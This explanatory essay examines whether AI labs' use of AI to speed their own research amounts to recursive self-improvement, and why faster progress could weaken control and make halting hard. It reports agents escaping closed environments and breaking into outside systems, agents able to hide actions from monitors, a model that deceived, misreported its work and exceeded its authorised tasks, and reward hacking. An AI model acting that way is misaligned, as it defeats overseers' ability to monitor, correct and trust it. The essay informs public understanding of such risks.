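An intermediate definition requires AI to lead the work while people supervise, which is close to what Anthropic measures with the index it published in September 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it had not reached AL5 in any area. "Leads" is a poor word to use with the public because it sounds as though Claude decides what to research. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work done by AI.

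The strictest definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) allows no human involvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Scribner both define RSI this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes "full recursive self-improvement" when he means this kind, which avoids ambiguity.

The headline "AI has begun to improve itself" therefore has at least three meanings:

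| Definition of RSI | Has it begun at Anthropic? | What the headline would mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes in any way | Yes, years ago | Engineers use existing models to help build new ones |
| AI leads the work and people supervise | For about a quarter of the measured work | AI completes many research tasks from a general instruction, and people oversee them |
| No people take part | No | An AI system designs and trains its successor alone |

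A remark about AI improving itself can change meaning as people repeat it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" (RSI). It also quotes a later reaction that turned this into "potentially achieves RSI" and set it beside Amodei's call for the government to step in. Amodei wants to restrict AI that builds its successor with no human involvement, which he says is beyond today's AI but may be possible in the near future. It isn't clear from the quoted remark whether Kilpatrick was using the term in that sense.

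In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science (*Could AI ever build itself?*) that if people hand over responsibility gradually, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. A writer can avoid most of this difficulty by describing what the AI did and what people still did, instead of using the term "recursive self-improvement."

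### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

None of these definitions settles whether the process speeds up. Good assumed that machines designing better machines would produce an intelligence explosion. A more capable AI should do research faster, but the research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the process speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

In a simple model of this process, AI does all the research, and an AI twice as capable does it twice as fast. Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. The more work each new discovery takes compared with the last, the lower r is.

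If r = 0.5, each doubling of the research total raises capability by half a doubling, so the total has to double twice for capability to double once. If the total starts at 1 unit, it has to reach 4, which takes 3 units of new research. For the next doubling in capability, it has to reach 16, which takes another 12 units. The AI is now twice as fast but has four times as much work to do, so the second doubling takes twice as long as the first.

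For any r, each doubling in capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, and the AI doing it is twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the sequence runs as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
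| 2 | 12 months | about 8.5 months | 6 months |

AI does all the research in all three rows, so each row meets even the strictest definition of RSI, but the process accelerates only when r is above 1. A writer who goes straight from "AI can build better AI" to "an intelligence explosion will follow" has assumed that r is above 1 without saying so. A low r is not entirely reassuring, because capability still doubles every year at r = 1 and still grows at r = 0.5.

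With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. In the model, AI would therefore become infinitely capable within that time. This is impossible, and the model produces this result because it leaves out real limits on research. Experiments need compute, so a faster researcher without more chips ends up waiting for a free machine. Making more chips takes factories, electricity and time. Some experiments also can't be sped up.

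If three of the first 12 months go to a training run that can't be shortened, only the other nine can shrink. With r = 2, the first three doublings then take 12, about 9.4 and about 7.5 months. Progress still accelerates, but no doubling can take less than three months. r could also change, because later discoveries may take more work. And since capability has no agreed unit, nobody can simply look up r. The model helps show what people disagree about, but it is a poor basis for predicting a date.

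### Why 80 percent of the code is not five times the speed

In practice, AI does only some of the research, and the rest limits the pace. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's systems. Leaving people a fifth of the code to write would make the work five times as fast only if writing code were the whole job and Claude's share took no time.

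Consider a research project that takes ten weeks. People spend five of them writing code and the other five deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. An AI system then makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes half a week. The project now takes 5.5 weeks, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

If coding takes up five weeks of a ten-week project, doing it instantly would still leave five weeks of other work, so the project could go at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It also applies in a kitchen, where a machine that chops vegetables instantly doesn't shorten the three hours a stew needs to cook.

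Counting lines of code creates a similar problem. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had barely changed in the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code and not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Journalists who quote the eightfold figure should include Anthropic's caveat that it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

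Staff estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people judge their own productivity.

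Even if the employees were right, the company could be moving only twice as fast as before. If 55 percent of the work went 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. METR also estimates a twofold speedup for Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published on 5 November and is the most detailed outside evidence so far. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

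Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic", which may lead readers to assume Anthropic paid for it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, states more precisely that Anthropic invited METR, which accepts no compensation for its evaluations but does receive access and tokens, the units companies use to measure how much their models are used.

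As a condition of the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. His reasons may be good, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

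METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is METR's judgement, although the blogger thezvi calls it a confidence interval when quoting the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On a narrower measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

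"Twice as fast" therefore refers to how quickly the models improve. It does not mean that Claude is twice as clever as it was a year ago or that it answers in half the time.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. This figure is unrelated to the 80 percent of code that Claude writes, and an article that includes both should distinguish them. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. People at Anthropic told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers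 organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes one of them as saying that promising directions turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks" (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

The estimate is open to several objections. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it analysed the benchmark scores in other reasonable ways. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different argument. He argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that the trend is less steep without that jump.

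Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. This may well be true, but sceptics would have to accept an argument they cannot see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli offers a more helpful check, because he tested the result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

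The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In November, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a finding of rapid progress was convenient for it. But METR's findings were not entirely favorable to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set this threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Its public report in August put the acceleration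 at less than double. According to Rodriguez, the company's private figures worked out at 1.97 times.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that one day earlier the company had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true, because the filing was based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The headline "Claude crosses safety threshold" would therefore have misdescribed the filing.

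None of this shows that progress will keep accelerating. Its speed could double once and then stay the same for years. METR saw no bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. But it said it was not confident, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Rodriguez goes further and imagines that if the speed-up keeps climbing, two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks, though readers will need help noticing that condition.

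Forecasts that people have attached to the report need the same caution. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. This is his opinion, and METR did not measure it. A sentence that stays within the evidence would be: "An outside group that saw Anthropic's private data thinks the company's AI is improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI now helps with the research, but the public cannot check most of that evidence."

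### What the sceptics doubt

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that programs that improve with feedback have existed for decades. The checkers programs that worried Wiener were of this kind, and they never produced anything more capable than a checkers player. In Bentley's view, a system that improved itself without limit would have to enhance its own training and hardware, then test the result exhaustively in the real world. AI still depends on human expertise and physical equipment for all of these steps.

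A language model cannot build a chip factory by writing code faster, and some real-world tests cannot be hurried. This is a strong argument against the strictest kind of recursive self-improvement happening soon. It is a weaker argument against what METR reported, because people at Anthropic supply the expertise and other companies supply the chips. With that help, AI can speed up research for years. It is unclear when a shortage of hardware would start to slow that research down, and the public cannot judge this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

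Thickstun doubts the quality of AI's contribution. Prominent researchers, including OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, have tried for years to get AI models to train and improve new AI systems. Thickstun thinks those efforts brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. A more recent experiment fits that description. Live Science reports that a system called A-Evolve-Training modestly improved a medium-sized language model's benchmark scores by trying out training techniques over four rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next.

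Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, disagrees with Thickstun about what comes next. He thinks companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps, and points to the rising share of research that Claude does at Anthropic. The rising share means AI is doing more of the work, but that work may not include the ideas that matter most. McCandlish gives the sceptics some support, because he reads METR's report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

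Salvaggio explains why this may be hard to change. Training on answers that a computer can check has made models good at code, but a computer cannot check whether a research question is worth asking. He also thinks a closed loop of AI systems improving one another would run out of variety, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until only noise remains. Something outside the loop has to supply new information and notice when the work has gone wrong.

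His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026 by Kirgis and colleagues. They took research questions from unpublished papers, gave them to AI agents that had not seen the papers, and asked the original researchers to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept using approaches that had plainly failed, and the researchers rejected their work. The experiment covered only two papers, so it cannot establish a general limit, and companies have since trained more capable models. The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that agents did well on problems that came with a score to improve.

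Another problem with a loop without people is how to tell whether each new model is really better. Researchers who proposed a five-level scale of self-improvement, described in Live Science, accept that a system might exploit weaknesses in the tests instead of improving. This behavior, called reward hacking, could be mistaken for rapid progress.

The sceptics and METR both describe today's AI as a powerful assistant to human researchers, but they disagree about how soon it could do the research without them. An explanation for the public can avoid taking sides by saying "AI speeds up the people who build AI, and nobody has shown that it can replace them."

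### Why faster improvement could make control harder

Faster improvement does not by itself take control away from people. Computer chips improved rapidly for decades and remained just as easy to switch off. Public accounts often go from "AI is improving faster" to "people will lose control" without explaining the link. That link concerns the work people have to do between one model and the next, when they look for the faults described in the previous section and try to correct them.

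Some of that work takes a fixed amount of time. If testing a model properly takes three months, it fills a quarter of the time between models when a new one arrives every 12 months, half when one arrives every six, and all of it when one arrives every three. Rodriguez adds that the untested model may already be working on its successor. Anthropic has responded with a rule that it will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

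The arithmetic is sound, but a company can always choose to wait, so lost testing time results from its decisions as well as the technology. Outsiders also struggle to find out how much time companies actually take. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the 14 days, and that the company decides which work is exempt as safety research.

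Testing might speed up as well. If agents can find and repair known faults in days, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, safety work could keep pace with other AI research. That depends partly on how much safety work companies do. In one week of July 2026, safety received about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, or about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power.

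Faults can also pass from one model to the next. Developers use existing models to write training text, grade answers and write the code that runs the training. If a grader gives flattering answers higher scores, the new model will learn to flatter. OpenAI's goblin habit spread partly this way. If new models had come out twice as often, the habit might have got into more of them before the company traced the cause.

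In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then showed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The researchers transferred harmful tendencies in a similar way. The effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting point. Successive models from one company may or may not share one. There is therefore good evidence that traits can pass between models without anyone noticing at first, but much less evidence that a dangerous trait would survive several generations of testing and retraining.

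The third difficulty is how much work people have to review. Engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time directing Claude and checking the code it writes, and there is several times more of that code than in 2024. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

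No staff could read a billion decisions, so people at Anthropic arguably already depend on software to flag which ones to check. This doesn't by itself mean they have lost control, since banks also rely on software to pick out suspicious payments. A low number of blocked decisions may mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, but it may also mean that the monitors miss things, and these figures don't show which. To find out, someone would have to plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones, count how many the monitors catch, and repeat the test with each new model.

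## Why AI development may be hard to halt

A company that doubts its monitors can stop work and fix them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work for safety reasons, so the flat statement that AI "cannot be stopped" is false of a single company today. Beyond that, the answer depends on what needs to stop:

| What needs to stop | Who could do it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One running system | Whoever operates the computers | Noticing the problem in time |
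| One company's training | Its managers, or a government with power over it | Losing ground to rivals |
| The whole field | Many companies and several states together | Knowing that the others have stopped too |
| Use of published or stolen weights | Nobody, reliably | Copies that no one can find |

OpenAI's two-week pause affected only one company's training, so it is too narrow an example for an article about whether AI could be stopped. Stolen model weights are the hardest case, and an article that relies on them makes the other cases look hopeless too. A developer can't delete copies that other people hold, but even a leaked model doesn't become more capable unless someone trains it further or gives it better tools.

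### "Why not just unplug it?"

It is sensible to ask why we can't just unplug an AI system, and people who reply that a clever machine would outwit us overlook the cases where unplugging works. A model runs on computers that need electricity, so switching it off solves the problem if the operator notices the problem, the system runs nowhere else, and nobody urgently needs it. OpenAI did something like this in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

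Unplugging an AI system fails if nobody notices the problem in time. Under rules OpenAI published in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects it, long enough for an agent that takes a step every five seconds to take 720 steps. For its Astra models, OpenAI has since added monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically.

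Both arrangements depend on the monitors detecting the activity. OpenAI did not trace the July break-in to its own agents until about a week after it ended. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

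Shutting down a model can also fail if someone has copied it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable hard drive. A fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 13 minutes. Whoever took the file would still need expensive chips to run it, but a state or a large company would have them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal.

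People can also depend on a system too much to switch it off, like the firm whose staff no longer knew how to do its purchasing by hand. If a hospital group relied on AI in that way to order its medicines, switching it off would mean cancelled operations. Its managers could still do it, but they would want strong proof of harm first, and by the time they had that proof the harm might be serious.

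A fair reply to "Why not just turn it off?" is that you can, if you notice the problem in time, the system runs only on your computers, and you can manage without it. Any of these conditions can fail without the machine resisting shutdown, though "The Off-Switch Game" showed that some machines could have a reason to resist.

### The halts of 2026

| Company | What it halted | How long |
|---|---|---|
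| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, after the July break-in | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations, disclosed on 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, after a security incident in September | 11 days, until 1 October |
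| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from text, followed by rounds of reinforcement learning, which score the model's attempts at tasks.

OpenAI's first pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (TIME, 2026) reported that the company had paused "frontier training efforts". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) more carefully described a pause in "some aspects" of training, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September, four days after it had restarted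 the largest run.

The September pause went further and lasted 11 days. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company described the work on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so articles from the weeks in between may wrongly treat the pause as still in force.

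OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not halt its training programme. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the model's successor was released seven weeks later. It also reports Anthropic's view that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

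In November, Anthropic decided to delay the start of a training run, but some accounts described the decision inaccurately. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly calls it a delay. A widely read forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls it a pause, although the run had not yet begun. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, first says that the company was "holding off releasing its next model" and only later describes the decision correctly. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei says the company will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

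Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blog still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. After OpenAI's first pause, some people online suspected that "paused for safety" could become a cover story for training runs that had gone badly, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article adds that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

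These halts show that a leading AI company can stop important work for weeks and start again, but they are weak evidence about whether it could stop for years. Exame reported that by late November, staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision.

### The race in numbers

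A company that stops for longer than its lead loses that lead. Amodei writes, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, while its closest rival carries on at the same pace. The rival reaches the next level of capability three months after the leader would have. The leader has given up a year, and the world has gained three months. (The world gains more if the rival was relying on the leader's discoveries.)

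A simple game shows why this makes stopping difficult. Two companies each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for company A, and the game is the same from company B's side.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A gets one more point by racing in either case, so it races no matter how much it trusts B. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

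Suppose the company that races alone is also in danger, perhaps because its own system could cause a disaster, so it gets 2 instead of 4.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 2 | 1 |

A now does best by pausing if B pauses and by racing if B races. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

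Pausing is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is above one half. If each company thinks the other is more likely than not to pause, both can pause and neither gains by continuing alone. This is often called an assurance game because the players lack assurance about each other.

The worse the outcome of pausing alone, the more a company must trust others to pause. If a company that pauses alone gets −2 instead of 0, p must be above three quarters. A pause is also harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose there are ten, and a pause is worthwhile only if all of them join. If each of the other nine is 95 percent likely to pause, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do so is only about 63 percent.

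An outside authority can also change the prisoner's dilemma by penalizing racing. Racing is better by one point, so an expected penalty of more than one point makes pausing the better choice, whatever the rival does. The threat only works if someone can detect racing. The authority has to catch more than half of those who race if the penalty is 2 points, and more than a tenth if it is 10 points.

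### Which game are the companies playing?

Several facts fit the prisoner's dilemma. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an explanation that starts from one developer pausing alone, which is the 0 in both tables. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Investors were already pressing OpenAI in August. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to 6.7 billion dollars, while its operating loss grew to 12.3 billion,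 and that some shareholders were disappointed.

Other facts fit the assurance game. The danger has reached the companies themselves. OpenAI's own agents broke out, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. A company that meant this would not score racing alone at 4 points. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which is sensible in an assurance game. Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Such an offer is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the others accepted.

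The events of August do not fit either table well. In both tables, a company that expects its rival to race should race too, but OpenAI paused while Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI may have paused because a two-week delay did it little harm, or because continuing with faulty safeguards looked worse than falling behind. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training environments. Part of the apparent contest may therefore have arisen because neither company knew how much the other had slowed down.

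The most likely interpretation is that a company can practically take a short pause to fix a known fault even if no other company does, but can't do the same with a long pause. Nobody has tested the claim about long pauses.

### Attempts to agree

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators employee-level access, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Altman and other industry leaders also called for a slower pace that month. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator inside a company can check whether it has really paused development, which helps with trust, but the company remains free to end the pause.

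President Trump and six technology companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei points out that it recommends steps similar to his first one, but it is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it faces no legal penalty. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks. A hotline is useful for warning the other government of an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. In his third step, Amodei also asks China to cooperate while the United States restricts China's access to chips. The two aims can support each other, since American companies would lose less by pausing if they had a longer lead, but China has an obvious reason to object.

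In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. They would need a common measure, and he suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the main difficulty is that laboratories use different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's own graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A ceiling set just above GPT-4 on this measure would have allowed all that progress. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

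Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that their proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. It therefore gives no value for the chance of detection or the penalty in the race example. In his second essay, published a few hours earlier, Amodei tries to supply both through a law under which public agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block their training or release. Neither proposal would stop AI development. Congress has not yet passed a law like the one Amodei proposes, and an American law would not bind a Chinese company.

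### Could anyone check that the others had stopped?

Halting the whole field would require a way to catch cheats, and the most promising one is to track hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to regulate than data or ideas. Inspectors can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same facts when they call for an international ban, under which the relevant chips would be gathered in places that inspectors can watch.

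Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model weights they are processing, so that inspectors could later check what a company had trained. Rival states could use this method only if each let inspectors into some of its most sensitive facilities.

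A limit on chips also weakens as methods improve. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and researchers halve that number every year, it will need only 12,500 in three years, and those would fit in a smaller building that is harder to find. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Counting chips could make it possible to verify a halt of a few years, but a permanent halt would need limits that keep tightening, and probably limits on research as well.

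A one-sentence summary could be, "One company can stop, and some have for a few weeks, but the companies have no agreed way to all stop and check on each other."

### The argument that a halt would be a mistake

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but opposes a halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI's benefits in medicine, science and the fight against poverty are too great to give up, and that developers can make it safe. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely.

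The point about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt by one company or one country, as the three-month example shows, but a much weaker one to a halt that both the United States and China follow and can verify. The point about benefits applies to any halt. People die when a treatment is delayed, so a halt needs to prevent more harm than it causes, and people who favour one should say how long it would last and what would end it. Some critics also worry that chips would pile up during a halt, so that progress would jump when it ended. That depends on whether the halt also covers chip production.

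Amodei's argument depends mostly on his belief that developers can build AI safely, which people who want a halt reject. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whoever builds superintelligence first with present methods, everybody loses, including the builder. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks small. He also objects that Anthropic helps to create the race that makes stopping infeasible. The company wants to lead so that others will copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies it.

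Amodei also runs a company that profits from continued AI development, as do most of the people best placed to judge whether stopping is feasible. That is a reason to look for outside evidence, but it does not make his argument about authoritarian states wrong.

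## What the audience believes and what the explanation is for

Anyone explaining to the public why advanced AI is hard to control has to decide first whether they want to inform people, persuade them or mobilise them. An explanation that achieves one of these aims can look like a failure when judged by another.

Suppose 100 people read an article about AI and control. Beforehand, 30 of them think a chatbot could already escape permanently, 30 think software can only follow its program, and 40 have no opinion. The article corrects both mistakes, so the first group worries less, the second worries more, and average worry doesn't change. The article succeeded if the writer wanted to inform people, but failed if the writer wanted to make them worry. Spreading the first group's mistake to everyone else would have served that second aim better.

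| Aim | It worked if readers | What the explainer owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Can restate the claim, the evidence and the best objection, whatever they then conclude | The strongest evidence on each side, and a clear line between what has happened and what might |
| Persuade | Come to share the explainer's view, for reasons that hold up | An open statement that this is an argument, and no silence about facts that could change their minds |
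| Mobilise | Do something, such as signing a petition | The honesty owed in any argument, plus an account of what the action would achieve and who is asking for it |

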